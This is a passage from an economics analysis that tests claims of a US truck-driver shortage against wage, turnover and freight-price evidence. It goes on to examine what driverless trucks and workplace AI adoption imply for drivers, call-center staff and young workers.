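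David Blank and George Stigler, who studied engineers in 1957, reasoned that employers who are short of workers will bid up their pay, so pay in an occupation with a shortage should rise relative to pay in others that need similar training. Truck drivers' pay is usually compared with pay in home building, which Global Insight also treated as a main alternative. Burks and colleagues found that construction workers had earned more per hour than workers in long-distance trucking since about 2000, except in 2011 and 2012, when the gap nearly closed after the housing crash. The National Academies extended the comparison to 2024 and found that the gap had widened again to roughly $5 to $10 an hour.

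Both comparisons include staff who do not drive, because no data series covers only long-haul truckload drivers. Driving also looks worse when measured by hourly pay than by annual pay. Heavy truck drivers earn somewhat more per year than other blue-collar workers, partly because they work longer hours.

A more basic limit is that the test assumes employers respond to a shortage by raising pay. The employer with monopsony power in the opening section wanted an eleventh worker at $20 an hour but would not raise everyone's wage to get one. If many carriers did the same for years, they would have unfilled jobs at the going wage while relative pay stayed flat, and the test would find no shortage. So the wage comparison is better evidence that carriers have not tried very hard to outbid other employers than that they have always had enough drivers.

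Kenneth Arrow and William Capron described in 1959 how a shortage could last even though employers do raise pay. If demand keeps growing and workers take time to respond, supply never quite catches up. The size of the shortage then depends on how fast demand grows and how long the response takes:

shortage = growth in drivers needed per year × delay in years

The ATA's own freight forecast allows a rough calculation. Spear (2026), the association's president, told a Senate subcommittee that trucks carried about 11.4 billion tons in 2023 and would have to carry another 2.7 billion a year within a decade. That is growth of about 2% a year. If the need for drivers grows equally fast, the country's roughly 2 million tractor-trailer drivers would have to increase by about 43,000 a year. With a delay of six months, the lasting shortage would be about 21,000 drivers, or 1% of the workforce. A lasting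 shortage of 160,000 would take growth of 320,000 drivers a year. (The calculation assumes that carriers replace retiring drivers in time, since they can see retirements coming.)

Demand has not grown steadily either. Shippers buy truckload service through contracts that fix a price for many loads, or on a spot market for single loads. Spot prices react faster, so a steep rise in them is a sign that trucks or drivers are short, and a spot price below the contract price is a sign that there are too many. A National Academies committee found that from 2014 to mid-2024, every period of rising prices was followed by a period of falling prices. The largest swing came with the pandemic. The committee concluded that claims of a chronic shortage "do not hold up to economic scrutiny".

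### The association's reply

When Burks and Monaco published their study, Bob Costello, the ATA's chief economist, replied that the association had always said the shortage was mostly in one segment, long-haul truckload. That segment employs only about a fifth of tractor-trailer drivers, so it could have a shortage even if the occupation as a whole responds normally to pay.

This is a fair objection to the studies of who enters and leaves truck driving, which cover all heavy truck drivers, but not to the evidence on freight prices, which comes from truckload itself. The objection also makes the forecasts harder to believe. About 313,000 people drove for general long-distance truckload carriers in 2022, or about 400,000 including specialized carriers that operate similarly. If most of the 160,000 missing drivers belonged in that segment, it would need roughly 40% to 50% more drivers than it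 had.

The reply also concedes much of the economists' point. The same license qualifies someone to drive for a supermarket's own fleet or for a less-than-truckload carrier, which combines small shipments from many customers. Costello's 2019 report notes that these employers generally pay more and get drivers home more often. If those employers can find drivers and truckload carriers cannot, the country has people able to do the work, but too few of them prefer the truckload carriers' offer. Burks and colleagues agree with Costello that truckload carriers have a real problem, but they identify it as high turnover, which keeps managers recruiting and so feels like a shortage.

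### From too few drivers to too few good ones

The ATA changed its position at its annual conference in San Diego in October 2025, where Costello said that the country had "a quality problem around drivers, much more so than an absolute number". Spear told the same audience, "We don't lack people with CDLs" (commercial driver's licenses), and said that carriers lacked drivers who met their standards on safety, sobriety and English. Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025) contrasted these remarks with the association's earlier claim that the industry was 80,000 drivers short. Overdrive, a magazine for independent truckers, had long disputed that claim.

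Carriers' worries had changed too. The American Transportation Research Institute, a research group associated with the ATA, asks the industry each year to rank its main concerns. The driver shortage came second in the first survey, in 2005. In 2021 it came first for the fifth year in a row, with more than four times as many first-place votes as the next issue, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. It was still second in 2023, but fell to ninth in 2024 and twelfth in 2025, its first time outside the top ten. Fleet Maintenance's *ATRI Top Concerns* attributed the fall to a three-year-old freight recession and declining employment in trucking. The age structure of the workforce cannot have improved enough in four years to explain the fall, so complaints of a shortage seem to have followed freight demand much more closely than demographics.

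The survey's overall ranking combines the answers of drivers and carriers. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Bye-bye driver shortage* (2025) reports that the carriers' own ranking still put finding qualified drivers fifth and keeping them sixth. Drivers ranked their own pay first.

The wage test also applies to a shortage of qualified drivers. If carriers had been competing for a small number of safe, experienced drivers, those drivers' pay should have been rising quickly. According to the institute's figures, driver wages had risen by 2.4%, half a percentage point less than inflation. This average could include larger raises for the best drivers, but it gives no sign that carriers were generally competing for them.

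### The government removes drivers

While the ATA was revising its claim, the federal government was reducing the number of people allowed to drive trucks. It tested drivers' English and limited non-domiciled licenses, which states issue to people whose legal home is in another country.

- In April 2025 President Trump ordered stricter enforcement of an existing rule that truck drivers must be able to read and speak English. An inspector who doubts that a driver understands instructions must now conduct an interview and a test on traffic signs. A driver who fails has to stop driving immediately, according to the legal publisher Chambers.
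- In September 2025 the Department of Transportation issued an interim rule that restricted non-domiciled licenses to people with certain kinds of lawful status, mainly holders of three types of work or investor visa.
- On November 13, 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington suspended the interim rule while it reviewed the case.
- On February 13, 2026, the department published a final rule to replace the interim one. Transport Topics' *Enforcement Tightens Truck Capacity as Rates Show Early Lift* dates it from March 16, which was apparently when it took effect.

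Enforcement continued through 2026. In April, the chief executive of Knight-Swift, a large carrier, was also hoping Congress would pass Dalilah's Law, a bill to toughen the English requirements.

About 200,000 people held non-domiciled licenses, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy at one point estimated that the industry would lose 194,000 drivers. That is about 5% of the 3.6 million professional truck drivers the ATA counts, or nearly a tenth of tractor-trailer drivers if all 194,000 drove tractor-trailers. An immigrant advocacy group quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking says nearly one in six American truck drivers was born abroad, which would be about 600,000 people. Most foreign-born drivers therefore probably hold ordinary licenses, which the rule does not affect. Some analysts nevertheless predicted that the industry could lose 614,000 drivers to the wider immigration crackdown.

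Nobody knows how many drivers have left. The government set out to stop renewing the licenses, so drivers would leave gradually as their licenses expired. Some may have quit earlier, and others may never have applied. The department also closed driving schools that it considered inadequate.

Asked about a possible shortage in October 2025, Duffy said that the country had enough American drivers, and that people with no license or an unlawful one had taken the work for less and driven prices down. The ATA told Overdrive that there was "excess capacity in the market" and that losing 200,000 drivers or more would not hurt. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier position, because an industry that had been 80,000 drivers short for years should have been alarmed at the prospect of losing 200,000.

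### How pay responded

The effect took several months to appear. Analysts who discussed the outlook for 2026 with Heavy Duty Trucking mostly said the rules had not yet done much to reduce the number of trucks and drivers available to haul freight. Early in 2026, Derek Leathers, chief executive of the carrier Werner, said the industry was only in the "early innings", as reported in FreightWaves' *2026* (2026).

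By the end of March the market had clearly tightened. A U.S. Bank freight index shows that American shippers spent 21.8% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier but moved only 0.6% more shipments. When prices rise steeply and volume barely changes, the likely cause is a fall in supply. Part of the extra spending went to fuel, though, and by October fuel prices had become the industry's greatest concern, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking industry's greatest concern* (2026).

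Raises for drivers followed:

| Date (2026) | What carriers did |
|---|---|
| June | GP Transco raised pay so that a first-year driver could earn nearly $100,000, and offered a 48-hour weekend break after two weeks on the road instead of three |
| July | A survey by two recruiting firms found that 26% of carriers had raised pay so far that year |
| September | Nussbaum and Roehl announced their second raises of the year |
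| October | Roehl offered experienced drivers $10,000 to join, paid in installments as they covered more miles |
| November | Pay changes reached a four-year high, and Werner, Knight-Swift and J.B. Hunt planned to keep spending heavily on recruitment into 2027 |

The trade press linked most of this to the loss of drivers. FreightWaves' *Truckload market's upswing ushers in driver pay hikes* described a recovery led by supply, with enforcement removing drivers since the previous autumn. The recruiters' survey reported in Lockridge's *Competition Heating Up for Truck Drivers* (2026) also found that sign-on bonuses had returned. Shaver's *Driver pay changes hit a four-year high* (2026) described wage growth as uneven. If 26% of carriers had raised pay by July, about three quarters had not. The counts in the table show how many carriers raised pay but not by how much, so they can't establish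 whether drivers have caught up with construction workers.

Roehl's $10,000 offer resembles the separate deals that let an employer with monopsony power hire cheaply. Spread over 100,000 miles, about a year's driving, it adds 10 cents a mile to a new hire's pay but leaves current drivers' pay unchanged. It may also do little for the industry as a whole, because an experienced driver who moves to Roehl leaves a vacancy at another carrier. Higher pay increases the total number of drivers only if it attracts new ones or persuades existing ones to stay longer.

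### What the episode says for each side

The economists' main prediction held up. Within months of the fall in the supply of drivers, carriers were offering more money and more time at home, without any change in the law to help them recruit. This supports the view that carriers could have offered more all along but had not needed to when drivers were plentiful.

But their other prediction, that new drivers would end the shortage within months, has not yet come true. *Why Hiring Truck Drivers Is Getting Harder* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the driver pool was still shrinking in late October 2026. *Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey* (Guthrie, 2026) described a survey from a month earlier in which carriers were more concerned about the driver shortage and turnover than about the economy.

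Arrow and Capron's reasoning can explain the delay. If drivers steadily lose their licenses, the effect is the same as steadily growing demand, so a shortage can last as long as the losses continue. Suppose the industry loses 194,000 drivers evenly over two years and needs six months to replace each one. It would be short by about 48,000 drivers throughout. Closing driving schools could lengthen the delay. The shortage would still be temporary, and a government decision would have caused it, not the aging workforce in the ATA's forecasts.

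The link between enforcement and pay is also less certain than the timing suggests. Costello called the rebound a "supply-driven recovery", but according to Transport Topics' *The Freight Market Has Finally Turned*, carriers were already leaving the industry before the crackdown because of weak demand and rising costs. Pay might have risen in 2026 anyway, as it did after earlier slumps. A comparison of states that had issued many non-domiciled licenses with states that had issued few, like the one Clemens and colleagues made for the bracero program, could separate the two causes. John Crum, who runs equipment finance at Wells Fargo, told Transport Topics that the effects varied by state.

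Large carriers welcomed the loss of drivers because most of them worked for other companies. Adam Miller, Knight-Swift's chief executive, told investors that the people leaving had little experience and had often worked for less than a livable wage. Carriers that had relied on those drivers had to park trucks, and some went out of business. Leathers expected freight prices to keep rising through 2026. Executives' claims about a shortage therefore depend partly on whose drivers are missing. In late 2025, when drivers were plentiful and cheap, the ATA said there were enough. By mid-2026 the large carriers were preparing to pay more. FleetOwner's *Driver pay is rising on fleet executives’ watch lists* quoted a senior J.B. Hunt executive as saying, "We’re going to have to invest".

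Critics of the industry can also point to the raises as evidence that carriers had been holding pay down by hiring people with few alternatives. The end of the bracero program in 1964 tested a similar claim, and domestic farm workers gained little because growers bought machines. Truckload carriers in 2026 were more like the melon growers, who had no harvesting machine and had to raise wages, because driverless trucks could not yet replace nearly as many drivers as carriers were losing.

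## Why do truckload carriers live with high turnover, and what would driverless trucks change?

Burks and colleagues argue that what truckload managers experience as a driver shortage is high turnover. Replacing a driver who quits costs money, yet carriers have lived with high turnover for about forty years. Burks and colleagues' explanation is that carriers accept it because keeping drivers would cost even more. If so, that affects what carriers would gain from driverless trucks.

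The ATA surveys its members on turnover, and the National Private Truck Council surveys private fleets, which firms such as supermarkets run to move their own goods:

| Type of carrier | Average yearly turnover | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Large truckload carriers (revenue of $30 million or more) | 92.7% | 1996–2023 |
| Small truckload carriers | 77.6% | 1996–2023 |
| Private fleets | 15.0% | 2005–2022 |
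| Less-than-truckload carriers, line-haul drivers | 11.8% | 2000–2022 |

Line-haul drivers take trailers between a less-than-truckload company's own terminals. The National Academies point out that the ATA does not disclose how many carriers answer its turnover survey, so nobody knows how well they represent the industry. But the gap in turnover has lasted through booms and recessions. Turnover at large truckload carriers fell to 39% in early 2010, when other blue-collar jobs were very scarce, which was still more than twice the usual rate in private fleets. By spring 2012 it was back up to 106%.

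A carrier's turnover rate can be near 100% even when most of its drivers stay all year. The ATA counts recruits who stay only a few days or weeks, so one job can add several departures. If 70 of a carrier's 100 drivers stay all year and each of the other 30 jobs loses three drivers, the turnover rate is 90%.

### Why drivers leave

New drivers leave most often. One carrier gave recruits free training if they stayed a year, but only 35% did. Half of the recruits who scored in the top quarter on an IQ test stayed the year, compared with one in four of those in the bottom quarter. The researchers thought new drivers struggled to work out how to earn enough.

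Truckload carriers send drivers wherever the next load is, so working hours shift between day and night, and drivers don't know when they will get home. Burks and colleagues compare drivers to balls in a pinball machine. Most carriers pay by the mile, using a standard distance for each trip, so a driver delayed by snow or traffic earns less that week. Recruitment firms in the industry list pay and time at home as the main reasons for quitting.

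Line-haul drivers also work long weeks, but they run between the same terminals. Regular work seems to reduce turnover. The National Academies cite a study in which truckload drivers who served one shipper for a long period left less often than drivers assigned random loads for the same pay.

### Competition on price

Truckload carriers could offer more regular work or higher pay, but they compete mainly on price. Someone who already owns a truck can set up as a carrier in two or three months for $5,000 to $10,000. Large carriers move a load for about the same cost as small ones, and shippers pay little extra for a well-known name. Few companies try to enter the less-than-truckload business, because a carrier there needs terminals in every area it serves, and a new one would run half-empty trucks between them until it won enough customers.

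A truckload carrier that wants fewer drivers to leave can pay more to make up for the working conditions, or it can send drivers home more often, which means empty miles and missed loads. Burks and colleagues model the choice between these costs and the cost of replacing drivers who quit.

### The cost model

Suppose each truck costs the carrier P_K a month and hauls ρ loads. Each truck has λ drivers, normally one, and the carrier pays W for each load with a driver aboard. More loads bring a driver more pay and less time at home. The model values the lost time at the square of the number of loads, so a driver's net benefit from x loads is

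W × x − x²

This is largest when x = W/2. With fewer loads the driver earns too little, and with more the driver is away too much. The quit rate, φ, depends on the gap between the loads the carrier assigns and the number the driver wants:

φ = β × (ρ − W/2)²

where β is drivers' sensitivity to bad conditions. Replacing a driver costs P_T, which stands mainly for training. The carrier's cost per load is then the cost of the truck, the driver's pay and the cost of replacing drivers:

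P_K/ρ + λ × W + λ × P_T × φ/ρ

The carrier chooses the workload and the pay that make this total as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

ρ − W/2 = ρ ÷ (β × P_T)

The left side is the gap between assigned and wanted loads. It is always positive, so carriers give drivers more work than they want at the pay on offer, and the gap is narrower when drivers are expensive to replace. Doing the same for ρ and combining the two conditions gives the quit rate at the lowest cost:

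φ = P_K ÷ [λ × P_T × (2β × P_T − 1)]

For a carrier with normal costs, the cheapest quit rate is never zero. If drivers had exactly the workload they wanted, the carrier could pay slightly less and lose almost nobody, because quits rise with the square of the gap between the workload drivers have and the one they want. If drivers instead began quitting in large numbers as soon as their workload was slightly wrong, the cheapest quit rate could be zero.

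Burks and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula, so the values used here are illustrative. With P_K = 5.4, P_T = 3, β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the cheapest quit rate is 5.4 ÷ (3 × 2) = 0.9, or 90%. The table compares it with the cheapest way of reaching lower rates.

| Quit rate | Loads per truck | Truck cost per load | Pay per load | Replacement cost per load | Total per load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
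| 90% | 2.01 | 2.68 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 5.37 |
| 45% | 1.84 | 2.94 | 1.78 | 0.73 | 5.45 |
| 0% | 1.64 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 0 | 6.57 |

Halving turnover takes a pay raise of about 32% and increases total costs by 1.6%. Truckload carriers typically aim to keep costs at about 90% of revenue, so a 1.6% rise in costs reduces profit by about a seventh. Eliminating turnover raises costs by 22%.

Some of the model's predictions contradict the industry's expectations. If training simulators make replacing a driver 10% cheaper, the carrier in the illustration cuts pay per load by a fifth and works drivers harder, and the quit rate rises from 90% to 118%. The ATA hopes that teenagers would mind long trips less than older drivers do. If that lowers β by 10%, the carrier again cuts pay by a fifth, and the quit rate rises to 106%.

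In the model, if replacing a driver becomes 10% more expensive, the carrier raises pay per load by about 16%, assigns slightly fewer loads, and its quit rate falls to 71%. This resembles 2026, when recruits became harder to find and carriers offered higher pay and more time at home. But the model assumes that a carrier willing to spend P_T can always find a recruit, so it can't show whether the industry has a shortage.

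### J.B. Hunt's experiment

J.B. Hunt, then the second-largest long-distance truckload carrier, provided the best real-world test of this reasoning. With turnover near 90%, it announced in 1996 that it would raise starting pay by 35%, close its school for new drivers and hire only experienced ones. It expected savings on crashes, recruitment and training to cover the cost. After the plan took effect in February 1997, turnover and crash rates both fell by about half.

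In March 2002 Hunt cut starting pay back to near its old level. Burks and colleagues conclude that higher pay with lower turnover was not cheaper. In the table above, halving turnover took a raise almost the same size as Hunt's and left the carrier slightly worse off, but the table's numbers are invented, so the match is partly luck.

Hunt's decision is harder to interpret because the company was also moving into intermodal freight, in which trains carry containers most of the way and drivers handle only the two ends. Its truckload operation shrank from 6,879 drivers in 2000 to 1,282 in 2012, while the number of intermodal drivers rose from 1,410 to 4,331. The recession of 2001 had probably also made experienced drivers easier to hire at lower pay. It is also unclear how much of the fall in crashes came from higher pay and how much from excluding beginners. The whole industry could not have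 stopped hiring beginners, because somebody has to train new drivers.

The experiment shows that a large carrier could keep far more of its drivers by paying them more. Other road users presumably benefited from the safer driving without paying for it, so the turnover rate that costs a carrier least may be too high for everyone else.

### Driverless trucks at the end of 2026

Hunt replaced long-distance driving with rail by moving to intermodal freight. Driverless trucks could replace long-distance drivers on routes without convenient rail service. In 2019 Costello thought these trucks were decades away from being a normal part of the industry, and in 2023 Burks and colleagues still agreed. That now looks too cautious, although very few are in service yet.

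Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, started driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 and later added night driving and routes to El Paso and Phoenix. It operated 10 trucks in December 2025 and fewer in early 2026, while it tested routes and prepared new hardware, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts its total at 440,000 miles by June, about what four drivers cover in a year.

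In July Aurora launched its second generation of trucks, and its chief executive told investors that it could put "hundreds of driverless trucks on the road this year" (Aurora, 2026). Aurora's target was 200 by the end of December. Roush, which fits the equipment, aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by then (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

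Kodiak AI, a Californian rival, has used driverless trucks since December 2024 to haul loads for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. By the end of September 2026, 37 of these trucks had completed about 58,000 hours of paid work, mostly at low speed, according to *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Kodiak's loads for J.B. Hunt and Werner still travel with a safety driver. Kodiak AI (2026) promised to start a driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, beginning with IKEA freight on Interstate 45 in Texas. On December 1, it was still nearing its highway debut, according to *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026).

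Other companies are close behind. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora sees ’27 revenues jumping 150% versus late this year* (2026), and the startup Waabi also says its system is ready for commercial use.

### What a driverless truck saves

Driverless trucks would save carriers the driver's pay, but they may save more by running for more hours. American rules allow a driver at most 11 hours of driving before taking 10 hours off. The run from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or roughly 17 hours at 60 miles an hour. A lone driver has to stop for 10 hours on the way, so the load takes about 27 hours. A driverless truck needs to stop only for fuel and inspections.

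Werner's Aurora trucks averaged more than 4,000 miles a week, according to an investor summary, AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock*. That is about 200,000 miles a year, twice what a typical driver covers. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year at a little over $2 a mile, which implies just under 200,000 miles per truck.

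Aurora charges that price for a complete service using its own trucks. From 2027 it wants customers to buy the trucks and pay at least 85 cents a mile for the driving system. Suppose a carrier's driver costs $90,000 a year including benefits, and the truck has fixed costs of $40,000 a year:

| Cost per mile | Driver, 100,000 miles a year | Driverless, 100,000 miles | Driverless, 200,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
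| Driving | $0.90 | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Truck | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Total | $1.30 | $1.25 | $1.05 |

Replacing the driver saves 5 cents a mile, and using the truck twice as much saves another 20. The real saving would be smaller, because heavier use wears trucks out sooner and somebody still has to move trailers at each end of the trip. But on these figures, a carrier would still want the driverless truck even if it had all the drivers it needed and paid them no more than they could earn elsewhere. The main reason is that the truck's cost would be spread over more miles, which neither the shortage explanation nor the bargaining explanation covers.

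### Partial automation and full automation

Burks and colleagues applied their model to a halfway stage, in which the truck drives itself on interstate highways while the driver sleeps in the cab. A carrier then needs fewer drivers per truck. If λ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the earlier illustration, the quit rate doubles from 90% to 180%. Pay per load rises by 41%, but so does each driver's workload. The carrier needs 65% fewer drivers and trains 29% fewer recruits.

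In the model, λ affects the quit rate only through P_K/λ, the cost of trucks per driver. If each driver keeps two trucks' worth of equipment busy instead of one, sending a driver home costs the carrier twice as much, so the carrier pushes drivers harder to stay on the road and turnover rises.

This result should not apply to driverless trucks. They don't sit idle when a driver spends the weekend at home, and the carrier's other trucks still have one driver each, so the quit rate that costs the carrier least stays at 90% for those drivers. Drivers who bring trailers to a highway terminal could sleep at home every night, which would remove one of the main reasons for quitting.

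### Does a shortage explain the purchases?

Supporters of driverless trucks often present them as an answer to a driver shortage. Paxton's robotics newsletter makes the usual argument that drivers are getting harder to hire even though the pay is good. Fong (2026) is more skeptical in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* but agrees that tighter licensing has made the trucks more appealing to carriers, although the developers emphasize safety and cost.

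The timing gives this argument limited support. Aurora began its driverless service in 2025, during a freight slump when even the ATA said there were plenty of trucks and drivers. Hirschbach Motor Lines signed a preliminary agreement for 500 Aurora trucks in April 2026, soon after the market tightened. But Aurora's system had also become cheaper and better tested by the time of the signing, and the agreement covers 2027 and 2028, so a lack of drivers may have hastened the decision without causing it.

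Driverless trucks have not filled the gap either. If each of Aurora's 200 trucks does the work of two drivers, they replace 400 drivers, about 0.2% of the 194,000 the Transportation Secretary expected the industry to lose.

A persistent shortage is a weak explanation because carriers can attract and keep drivers by paying more, as Hunt did. But paying more also makes driverless trucks more attractive. A 35% raise would increase the driver cost in the table from 90 cents a mile to about $1.22, and the saving from a driverless truck from 25 cents to about 57 cents. The reason to automate would then be the high cost of scarce labor rather than unfilled jobs.

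### Which drivers have something to lose?

The bargaining account applies only if workers earn rents or have enough power to win them. High quit rates suggest that most truckload drivers earn little or no rent, so carriers have little to capture by replacing them. Some experienced drivers may stay in their jobs and earn more rent, since a few jobs that are refilled repeatedly can account for most departures. Carriers also have some hold over beginners, who repay their training by staying on the job. The National Academies report that new drivers quit more often than experienced ones, at least once they have worked long enough to repay it.

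Driverless trucks are more likely to replace truckload drivers than to push them into accepting lower pay. In the cost table, a driver would have to accept about 28% less pay to match the cost of a driverless truck. Few would, because they can get other jobs that pay about as much as they earn now.

Turnover among line-haul drivers at less-than-truckload carriers is only 11.8%, which suggests that their jobs are much better than the alternatives. Their routes run between fixed terminals, mostly on highways, so they are also well suited to driverless trucks. In *Driverless?* (2018), the sociologist Steve Viscelli forecast that automation would threaten about 294,000 long-distance jobs, with about 211,000 at truckload carriers and 83,000 in less-than-truckload and parcel transport, which include some of the best-paid jobs in the industry. Viscelli expected more local driving jobs to appear,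 but warned that many could be badly paid.

Rent dissipation theory implies that carriers should automate the best-paid of these jobs first. So far, though, the largest planned purchase of driverless trucks is by Hirschbach, a truckload carrier, and Kodiak's driverless fleet works in the oil fields, which counts against rents as the main motive. Less-than-truckload carriers may also gain less from longer running hours, since some already use the same tractors for local deliveries by day and line-haul trips by night.

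High turnover means truckload carriers could replace drivers without dismissing anyone. A truckload carrier with 90% turnover that stopped hiring would lose half its drivers in about nine months, if they kept leaving at the same rate. A less-than-truckload carrier with 11.8% turnover would need almost six years. Less-than-truckload and parcel carriers would be more likely to need layoffs, and many of their drivers belong to the Teamsters union.

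On April 28, 2026, California lifted its ban on testing autonomous vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds. Teamsters California sued on August 5 to have the new rules repealed. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, describes the case as procedural. The union argues that the Department of Motor Vehicles avoided a required study of the economic impact and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. Days after the suit was filed, the department gave Aurora and Kodiak the first permits, which require a safety driver behind the wheel.

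The union says about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). This figure is higher than Viscelli's estimate for long-distance driving in the whole country, so it would have to include many local drivers or people in other occupations.

Even if the union wins, it may only slow driverless trucks in one state. Texas and Arizona already welcome them, and Aurora and Kodiak built up their driverless operations in Texas while California kept its ban. According to Fong, a bill before Congress would override state laws on driverless trucks with national rules.

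## Which AI deployments does each account predict?

Firms may buy driverless trucks mainly because the trucks can run for more hours, which has little to do with a shortage of drivers or with drivers' bargaining power. But most of the AI that firms use today is software that can do parts of many different jobs. Employers struggle to fill some of those jobs and pay well above the market for others, so the two accounts predict that AI will spread first in different places, and a simple cost-cutting account predicts a third pattern.

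### Three forecasts

If firms adopt AI because labor is scarce, it should spread first in occupations where vacancies stay open long, pay is rising faster than in similar jobs, and many workers are near retirement. These firms would have little reason to dismiss anyone. They would not replace workers who left, and those who stayed would keep their pay.

If firms adopt AI to weaken workers' bargaining power, or to avoid the higher wages it has brought them, AI should spread first in jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere. People seldom quit such jobs, so firms would have to dismiss some workers to save much money quickly. Pay would flatten for those who remained, and perhaps also at firms that could buy AI but had not.

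A firm that only wants to cut costs looks at how much it spends on wages and how much of the work AI can do. Its yearly saving is

B × a × (1 − k/w)

where B is the wage bill, a is the share of the work that AI can do, and k/w is the cost of AI relative to the cost of a worker for the same amount of work. Suppose a call center and a home-care agency each spend $10 million a year on wages. AI can do 40% of the work at the call center and 5% at the agency, at 30% of what workers cost. The call center saves $2.8 million and the agency $350,000.

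If pay rises by 20% at both, because of a union or because workers are scarce, the savings grow to $3.6 million and $450,000. The raise makes AI more attractive in both places, but the call center still saves eight times as much.

The source of a high wage therefore matters less when AI costs far less than any worker. In the warehouse example, a raise from $20 to $25 led the firm to automate because the machine cost almost as much as a packer. The gap is much larger for calls. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and at pennies with AI. A firm that trusted the AI would replace its agents even if they accepted half their current pay, though their wage would still determine how much they lost.

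### Forecasts for four occupations

| Occupation | If scarcity drives adoption | If bargaining power drives it | If cost-cutting drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center agents | Little AI, since employers recruit constantly but can usually fill their posts | Little AI, since high quit rates suggest small rents | Much AI, since software can handle many calls |
| Junior software developers | Little AI while technology firms are hiring less | Some AI, at firms that pay far more than others | Much AI, since it can write and test code |
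| Dockworkers | Little automation, since applicants outnumber places | Much automation, with dismissals or buyouts | Some automation, at ports busy enough to repay the equipment |
| Home-care workers | Much AI, since vacancies last and more people need care | Little AI, since pay is low and many workers quit | Little AI beyond schedules and records |

The first two accounts give nearly opposite forecasts for dockworkers and home-care workers, but neither occupation offers a clean test. AI cannot yet wash or lift a patient, so home-care agencies may want a machine that nobody sells, as mine owners did after losing immigrant workers in the 1920s. Agencies also can't easily end a shortage by raising pay, because public insurance covers much of the care at government-set rates. Scarcity might still lead inventors to work on care robots long before agencies buy any.

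Suitable cranes and vehicles exist for dock work, but union contracts limit what ports can install. A port may have few machines because its workers have enough bargaining power to keep them out, even though that power also gives the port a reason to want them.

Call centers and software firms are better places to test these accounts. AI can already do much of the work there, fewer union contracts limit its use, and only the cost-cutting account predicts heavy use of AI in both.

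### Where people use AI

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to rate 18,797 work tasks in 124 countries. The ratings covered whether current technology could take over a meaningful share of the labor at a reasonable cost, and whether it would mainly replace workers or help them. In these ratings, technology would mainly replace workers in clerical work but was more likely to help those in care and professional work. AI was less often central to automating physical work, which supports the forecast that it will change call centers sooner than docks.

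Garg and colleagues checked the ratings against data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI, in 95 countries. A type of work made up a larger share of Claude's use in countries where that work had a higher rating. The link was weak, with a standardized association of about 0.2 for broad activities and 0.02 for single tasks.

This fits the cost-cutting forecast, since people seem to use AI more where it can do the work. But the ratings do not measure vacancies or rents, so they cannot rule out the other accounts. The records cover what people ask Claude to do, not why an employer bought it. The US Census Bureau did ask employers for their reasons, but its survey covered 2016 to 2018, before the chatbots that now handle customers' questions.

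### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are more informative because they show who was hired, who left and what they earned. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of American workers through June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software engineering and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

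The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed jobs with employment in the less exposed ones, so it can be larger than the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. If employment in the less exposed jobs grew by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed jobs fell by about 11%. People who switch occupations also count twice. If five of every 100 young workers in exposed jobs move to an equally large group of less exposed ones, employment is 95 in one group and 105 in the other, a gap of almost 10% although nobody is out of work.

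The details fit cost-cutting better than either of the other accounts:

- The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Leaving posts empty is what a firm short of workers would do, but such a firm would be glad to hire a young applicant.
- Base pay did not adjust. If young workers had become scarce, their pay should have risen. If the threat of AI had weakened them, it should have fallen.
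- The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks. Where AI mainly helps workers, employment was flat or rising.
- Experienced workers, who are more likely to have built up rents, were safer than beginners. A firm that wanted to remove rents would have started with them.

Bargaining power may still have played a part, because dismissal records don't include young workers who were never hired into well-paid jobs and so missed out on pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a software developer's pay.

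Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they adjust for education. Some groups were also diverging before generative AI appeared, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and thought it had raised total unemployment only slightly. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernaes and Kostøl (2026) used records of all private-sector jobs in Norway and found that employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3%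 in the least exposed from October 2022 to February 2026.

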